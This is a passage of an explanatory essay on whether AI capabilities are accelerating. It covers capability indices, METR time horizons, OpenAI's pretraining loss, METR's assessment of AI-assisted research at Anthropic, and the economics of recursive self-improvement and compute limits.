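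The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks objected that the winning systems still contained human knowledge. Image-recognition networks, for example, owed much of their success to a human-engineered design that treats an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture. The comparison of the LSTM and the transformer fits both views. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with computing power, as Sutton would expect, but people had to invent the transformer. Other ideas were useless until models were large enough. Epoch AI's review suggests that learning from human feedback and training for reasoning would have been a waste of time with GPT-2.

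Progress through computing power therefore does involve an insight, the bitter lesson, but it is about how to build machines that learn. A sceptic can accept it and still say that researchers know little more than before about what intelligence is. The lesson also does not guarantee that today's models are the general method that will prove most effective. In a 2025 interview, Sutton doubted that they were, because they depend on enormous amounts of human writing, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

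Ilya Sutskever, who led research at OpenAI after AlexNet, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Companies had favoured scaling, in his view, because it was a safe investment with a predictable return. But he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what the models could do, and he thought they still generalised far worse than people. He also argued that research does not need the largest computers, since AlexNet used two graphics processors and the transformer no more than 64.

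Sutskever has a vested interest in this view, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has far less computing power than its biggest rivals. Anthropic's figures support him on the declining importance of larger training runs. They fit less well with his doubts about the models themselves, which improved greatly over the following year even though, as far as outsiders can tell, they were still transformers trained by prediction and reinforcement learning.

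## Whether AI capabilities are improving faster than before

Models can improve greatly in one year without improving faster than they did the year before. Comparing the two years requires a measure of ability, but ability has no natural unit, so whether progress seems to accelerate can depend on the measure used.

### The problem of scale

METR measures models by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its original figures showed the best models' horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Imagine a series of models that keeps exactly to this pace, starting from one hour:

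| Months | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Doublings since the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Plausible score on a fixed test of four-hour tasks | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours, because each period adds twice as many hours as the one before. It is steady when measured in doublings, which is a logarithmic scale. On the fixed test, it speeds up and then slows down, because no model can score above 100%. The models are the same in every row, so a claim that AI is accelerating means little without a stated scale.

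A sudden change of pace is harder to explain away. Let $A(t)$ be ability on one scale, and let a smooth increasing function $f$ convert it to another. The speed of progress on the new scale is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,f(A(t)) = f'(A)\,A'(t)$$

Over a short time $f'(A)$ hardly changes, so if $A'(t)$ suddenly doubles, the speed on the new scale doubles at the same moment. The right choice of $f$ can turn a gradual upward curve into a straight line, but it can't remove a sharp bend. A scale can, however, create a false bend if its units abruptly change size.

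### How the two main scales work

Any single test is useful for only a few years, because the first models to take it score near zero and later ones near 100%. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI joins many tests together with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. The method assumes that the share of test $j$ that model $i$ gets right depends on the gap between the model's ability $\theta_i$ and the test's difficulty $b_j$:

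$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $a_j$ describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. If $a_j$ is 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, one that is one unit better scores 73%, and one that is two units better scores 88%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one link the two, so GPT-4 and GPT-6 can share a scale even if they have few tests in common. Epoch then adjusts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic has adopted the method for its own index, according to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

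The formula has a choice of scale built into it. Rearranging it gives the odds of a right answer:

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=e^{\,a(\theta-b)}$$

Each extra ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor. A model series that gains the same number of points every year is therefore improving its odds exponentially, and if its yearly gains increase, its odds grow faster than exponentially.

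METR starts from human working times. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to its successes and failures, which in its simplest form is

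$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%. (The test scores for the imaginary models use this formula with $t=4$ and $\beta=1$.) This is the ECI's formula with the logarithm of $h$ as the ability and the logarithm of $t$ as the difficulty. Epoch works out how hard a test is from the scores of AI systems, whereas METR assumes that tasks are hard for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time people need.

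A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, so it doesn't mean that the model does half of each task or has an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who already knows it.

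### Epoch's test of eight curves

Anyone can draw an upward curve through past data, and a more flexible curve will always fit the past better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, therefore judged curves by how well they predicted later models. The researchers used four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index they built from several mathematics tests, and another they built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. They tried eight curves on each, where $y$ is ability and $t$ is time:

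| Curve | Formula | Progress it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | $y=a+bt$ | Steady |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Two straight lines | A jump, then a new steady pace |
| A line with at most one bend | Chosen automatically | Steady, or one change of pace |
| Line with a logarithmic term | $y=a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Very slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | $y=a+bt+ct^2$ | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
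| Power law | $y=a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $y=a+be^{ct}$ | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $y=a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Ability becomes infinite at date $t_0$ |

For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the scores of later models. They then added the later models one at a time, refitting the curves and making new predictions after each addition. They ranked the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. They also removed data points one at a time to check whether the ranking depended on any single model, and repeated the exercise with four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only each company's main releases.

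Three of the four measures showed acceleration. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The study used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line would mean exponential growth in hours, and acceleration means the horizon grew faster than exponentially.

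Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study cannot identify the exact pattern of growth. The researchers also chose where to divide the models after they knew that reasoning models had changed the field, which gave the separate lines an advantage that testing on later data doesn't remove. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did so in one step.

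Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch's researchers suggest this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and because developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. They also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

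The researchers warn that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. All three measures that show it concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But WeirdML, which was not among the three, also tests programming and is scored automatically, so checkable answers can't be the whole explanation. Its results suggest that the faster progress depends partly on letting models work at length, use tools and correct their mistakes.

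### ECI scores up to November 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 14 points a year after OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, before any reasoning model was released, and found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

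The April date may come from fitting two lines that have to meet. That September, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 4 points more than the best model without reasoning training. If one line rises by 6 points a year and the other by 14, and they are 4 points apart in September, they cross half a year earlier. A sudden jump in ability can therefore look like a change of pace that began some months before the jump.

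The best scores have since risen further. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later. Dividing the gain in the best score by the time it took gives these rates:

| Period | Best score at start and end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to December 2025 | 142.7 (o1) to 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 13 |
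| December 2025 to June 2026 | 155.1 to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 15 |
| June to November 2026 | 162.5 to 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 27 |

The last figure covers only five months, and each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. If Fable 5's true ability was at the top of its 90% range, the rate for those months falls to about 20 points a year. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds tests. A longer trend is more reliable, and Ivanov, writing at the end of November, cites an Epoch estimate of 16.6 points a year.

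### Time horizons and their limits

METR's time horizons also grew faster in recent years. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the doubling times:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
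| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR had no new-task results for models older than GPT-4, so it used their old-task results for the trend since 2019. The choice of tasks clearly affects the measured pace. With the new tasks, METR's time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper. Small differences in doubling time also become large differences in annual growth. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or growth of about 10 times a year, not 17.

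Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend after allowing for people's failed attempts, tasks that few people had tried, and tasks whose times METR had to guess. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The analysis could not rule out an error that grows with the length of the task. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short relative to the rest, and the slope would be wrong.

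A more serious problem is that the difficulty of tasks for AI may not rise steadily with the time they take humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems to estimate this relationship and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

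An uneven scale like this can create a false bend in the trend. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o had one of 5 or 6 minutes in May 2024. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour. Most of that rise was in the range where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so the apparent acceleration in 2024 was probably exaggerated. But some of the acceleration was real. Above half an hour, Fithian's results are close to the straight line that METR assumes, and the horizon rose from about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5 hours 20 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On average, it doubled in a little under four months, much faster than the trend since 2019.

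By late 2026, time horizons no longer clearly measured what the best models could do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a METR report, found that the abilities most useful in AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. A model's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts it would succeed half the time, and fitting that curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model completes nearly every task, its horizon lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a few results. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.5, whose horizon could have been anywhere from under 3 hours to over 12. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned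 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR could solve this by writing longer tasks, but it would have to pay people to spend days or weeks on each one. It has also built the METR Capability Index, which uses several kinds of results and does not depend on finding a single task length.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss has no ceiling at 100%, as a test score does, and a company can measure it on text it has never published. In November 2026, Pachocki released the losses of 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's internal code.

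overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. At those losses, a model typically gives the right token a probability ($e^{-L}$) of about 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to about 50%.

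Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two connected lines to the 13 results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old pace and about a year at the new one. They later widened the estimated speedup to between four and ten times, depending on how they fitted the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

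Choosing a convenient scale would not produce a bend this sharp. But the fit uses few models from after the bend, and the researchers chose the bend's date after seeing the data. The bend has several possible explanations, with very different implications for the future.

The least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI caught up on work it had failed to complete earlier. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that many observers believe OpenAI spent two years trying and failing to train larger models. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together at once. If OpenAI then applied two years of ideas using computing power it already had available, its models' loss would fall steeply for a while without any lasting change in the pace of research. gw regards this as the explanation that others must improve on.

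Earlier results give it some support. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 14 months later. So part of the fall in 2026 only returned OpenAI's main models to a level the company had already reached with GPT-4.5. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the autumn of 2026, when it reached 0.76, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one.

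The way OpenAI measured the loss may also exaggerate the bend. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. If each new token covered 5% more text, it would carry about 5% more information and be harder to predict. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then be equivalent to about 0.96 with the new tokens, so GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 would be an improvement of about 0.06 rather than 0.01. Correcting for this would make the earlier decline steeper and the bend in 2026 smaller, but it would not explain the rapid decline in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

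The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. Newer models also train on more code, so their results might improve faster on code than on other text. Ivanov checked this on 19 open-weight models and found that their losses on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together. But those were other companies' models, and OpenAI's test sample is its own code. Programmers reuse functions and habits throughout a company's software, so if OpenAI trains its models on other parts of that software, they could get better at predicting the sample without improving as much at anything else.

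Anthropic's results are the nearest thing to an independent check. In December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which METR compared with OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was almost flat. One would expect this if OpenAI had a backlog to clear and Anthropic did not. The two companies test on different code, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

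### When loss and ability move separately

The trend in OpenAI's loss bent in early 2026, but the ECI and METR's own index show no matching bend. In 2024, ECI scores began to rise faster while OpenAI's loss hardly moved. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 is larger, with similar losses but ECI scores 21 points apart.

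Techkoll describes a tentative explanation that three METR researchers offered in December. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before answering. Reinforcement learning increased that gain in 2024 and 2025, and test scores rose although the loss barely changed. If OpenAI's gains in 2026 came more from pretraining and less from longer reasoning, the loss would fall faster while scores kept rising at about the same pace.

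On this account, the two speed-ups were separate events in different parts of the training process, and neither measure alone can show whether progress as a whole has accelerated. It also makes the size of the change in loss hard to interpret, because a sevenfold increase in how fast the loss falls does not mean that models become more capable seven times as fast. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

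### Training aimed at the tests

Developers can train for METR's tasks, as Chollet thinks OpenAI did for the ARC puzzles. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only six tasks that took people two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. METR had published descriptions of many of its tasks. A developer could therefore have trained a model on similar contests and raised its time horizon considerably, without making it much better at other work.

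Even when a model passes a test without cheating, the result can overstate how useful the model is. In a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, researchers examined AI agents' repairs to real software. All of the repairs had passed the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half.

These objections apply more directly to the level of ability than to its growth. If half of all passing repairs were unusable in 2024 and half still are, the rate of improvement is unaffected. Test scores would show a false acceleration only if the gap between them and real usefulness widened over time. That could have happened after 2024, when developers greatly increased reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and the lack of acceleration on WeirdML is consistent with this. The same training could have affected both the ECI and METR's time horizons, so their agreement is weaker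 evidence than if they measured unrelated kinds of work. METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, at very different levels, but steady exponential growth would not show that the pace has increased.

### One speed-up or several

Progress can speed up once without continuing to accelerate. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that this has happened at AI companies. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's made a similar change in late 2025, when OpenAI's did not speed up again. Since each company seems to have sped up only once, nostalgebraist suspects that both changes had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. METR's assessors, by contrast, thought that AI's help with research probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

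Epoch's scores fit much of this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. It rose by about 25 points over the next year, to Claude Fable 5.2. The rate for the whole field may therefore have been high since June 2026 only because Anthropic, which was already improving at the faster pace, had taken the lead.

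OpenAI's latest results are harder to explain by a single change in training methods. The company's best score rose by about 16 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro, in April 2026, and by about 22 points a year from there to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That could be a second speed-up at OpenAI. But if GPT-5.5 Pro's true ability was near the top of its 90% range, the company's pace has not changed since 2024.

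## What is speeding AI up now, and whether it can last

How long a speed-up lasts depends on its cause. A new training method gives a boost that eventually runs out. But if better models make researchers faster, the researchers build even better models sooner, and the pace can keep rising. Researchers call this loop *recursive self-improvement*.

### The feedback argument

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion might not follow even if AI could do all the research. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so the same effort produces smaller gains over time. Progress speeds up on its own only if each gain adds enough research effort to more than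 offset this.

Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$r \times k \times u > 1$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the researchers set $r$ at 1. $k$ is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. The estimate from past models is 6.5. $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point. Given these values, $u$ has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

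If better methods raise efficiency by 10%, the next model gains about 0.6 ECI points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort rises by about 10%, which is just enough to produce the next 10% gain as quickly as the last. If each point adds more than 15%, each gain comes sooner than the one before, and if it adds less, the gains slow down unless the company hires more people or buys more chips.

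Cunningham's team put the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% growth per point, compounded. The researchers think the staff's estimate is too high, so on these numbers the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

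However, the result of this comparison depends on which estimates are used. The tripling of efficiency comes from the 2024 estimate for pretraining alone. With Epoch AI's later best guess of 10 times a year for all stages of training, and the same growth in effort, $r$ rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But the fourfold figure describes people's work, and research also needs computing power. If labour counts for a little over half of research effort, as in the formula Tadepalli uses, each ECI point has added only about 5%. These figures are averages, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

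In 2014, the writer Ramez Naam argued against a rapid intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, and so less intelligent than itself. The example assumes that the AI starts from nothing, whereas a real one could build on the team's work, but it shows why greater intelligence alone does not guarantee an explosion.

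### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence that using AI to build AI has begun to speed up progress significantly. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

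Using Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the assessors found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

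When the assessors included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. They suggested Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies'. The lower figure also fits nostalgebraist's account of a single speed-up at each company, because OpenAI had already sped up during METR's baseline period.

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the possibility that the company made one jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Adding the latest internal scores raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The public models alone leave that possibility open, so the evidence that best distinguishes a lasting change from a jump comes from models that outsiders cannot test.

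METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But researchers told the assessors that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though they saw "signs of life".

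Readers cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It told METR it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on the assessors' judgement. METR disclosed that one assessor had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. However, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that the figure reflects wishful thinking.

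METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### From faster coding to faster research

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model's ability depends on training compute as well as on the methods researchers improve. Suppose that each year training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 and better methods multiply its value by 6. In natural logarithms, compute adds 1.5 and methods add 1.8, for a total of 3.3. To double the total to 6.6 without faster growth in compute,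 methods have to add 5.1, which is 2.8 times their old rate.

Better methods in turn depend on both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, its speedup has to be the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra assumes that methods improve two to three times as fast, so researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner at this pace, so AI has to help more and more to maintain it. Cotra therefore roughly estimates that researchers would need to work 10 times as fast today. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a factor of about 12.

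More careful studies give smaller numbers, though they measure different things. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The speed-up over working without AI should be larger, because this study compared a newer model with an older one. But the result comes from a single task with a clear score.

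METR (2026) also asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median worker reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Such reports can be badly wrong. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them slower.

The gap between speed and value appears in Anthropic's own figures too. Its engineers each added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* admits that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Programming is only part of research. If it takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it $s$ times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

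$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/s}$$

as long as every project needs the same mix of programming and other work. For $s = 8$ the result is 1.8, and even instant programming would only double the pace.

Kwa (2026) argues that this bottleneck is too strict to fit the evidence. If projects really needed a fixed mix, researchers who spent all their time on the other half of the job could use at most twice as much code, and Anthropic's wrote eight times as much. Kwa therefore lets extra code substitute for some of the other work, with diminishing benefits:

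$$\text{research} \;\propto\; \text{code}^{0.5} \times \text{other work}^{0.5}$$

Eight times as much code then makes researchers about 2.8 (√8) times as productive. This result hardly changes when Kwa varies how easily code can replace other work.

The calculation assumes a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI tends to write longer code for the same job. If it uses 1.8 times as many lines, the real increase is about 4.4 times and researchers are 2.1 times as productive. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that code is 1.5 times as long and that half of the remaining increase has little value, which lowers the productivity estimate to 1.6 times. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times. Even if researchers were 2.8 times as productive, research overall would be only about 1.8 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power.

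These numbers date from mid-2026, and METR's assessors saw later models. But Kwa's estimate is well below Cotra's factor of 10. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how demanding even a factor of four would be if it referred to value. Anthropic would have to be equally happy with either its current AI or no AI and technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including their meetings and thinking. The essay describes this as very unlikely.

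Recent evidence weakens a common objection to the feedback argument, that AI helps with programming but lacks the judgement to choose good experiments. Anthropic compared models with human researchers on real research decisions, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025.

However, running more copies of an AI researcher may not help much. In July 2026, METR measured the return on spending when agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' first improvements cost less than that, but that the agents had almost stopped making progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. They compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches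 but can't reach the high ones, meaning that the agents find the easy improvements but not the harder ones.

AI may also help mostly with a few parts of the work. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each cost $1 million, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $2 million to $1.01 million, so efficiency almost doubles. Further improvements to the cheaper part then save almost nothing. Progress seems to accelerate while that part is getting cheaper, then slows again unless AI learns to improve the other part. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, if chips run at half their top speed, better code can at most double their speed.

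### How computing power could set the pace

Experiments need chips however good the researchers are. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if computing power is the only thing that limits the search for better methods. They assume that a model's time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$, and that efficiency improves according to the compute $E$ that a company spends on experiments:

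$$Y = F(A\,C), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \;\propto\; A^{1-\beta}\,E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas become harder to find and $\lambda$ how much extra experiments help. Dividing the second formula by $A$ shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This rate can stay constant only if $E^{\lambda}$ and $A^{\beta}$ grow equally fast. The growth rate of efficiency therefore settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that of experimental compute, and it can stay steady only if experimental compute also grows at a steady rate.

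Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Together with the assumptions, this implies that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew at half the rate, time horizons would double every 14 months instead of every 7.

The researchers checked one step of the argument on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute along roughly the same straight line for both families ($R^2$ of 0.91, or 0.95 after a correction for models with too little or too much data). The researchers did not consider the test decisive, because it covered only two families and there was some sign that the line flattens at the top.

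They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delays are longer for harder goals because more of the progress they require falls in the period of slower compute growth.

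The dates are already outdated, since time horizons have recently doubled in about four months. METR's findings also cast doubt on the proportional link, because Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. The model could still be right if compute for experiments grew faster instead. Tadepalli argues that it probably did, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Under Tadepalli's formula for software progress, doubling the rate of progress requires researchers to become 3.5 times as productive if compute for experiments stays on trend, but only twice as productive if that compute doubles too. Counting the extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

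AI is arguably part of the reason those chips are worth buying. But the distinction matters for the future, because an acceleration that needs ever more experimental compute will weaken when a company can no longer get more.

Methods whose benefit grows with scale could create a further limit. Gundlach and colleagues found that such methods accounted for most of the measured gain in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, with $A$ for the quality of the methods and $T$ for training compute:

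$$\text{capability} = \min(A,\,T) \times T$$

With $T = 10$, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company lacks the compute to use the better methods. In this world, a million brilliant AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would soon get stuck.

Researchers may have found methods that work at large scale only because they expected more chips every year. If the supply of chips were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, so the history of scale-dependent progress is a reason to doubt a software-driven explosion but doesn't rule one out.

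### Other brakes

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of the total, and they can't do so indefinitely. Epoch AI expects that their growth will eventually depend on how fast the world makes chips, and with AI capital spending already approaching $1 trillion a year, speeding up chip production would require dramatic economic changes. Data centres also need electricity and land. In the United States, local opposition helped to stop at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

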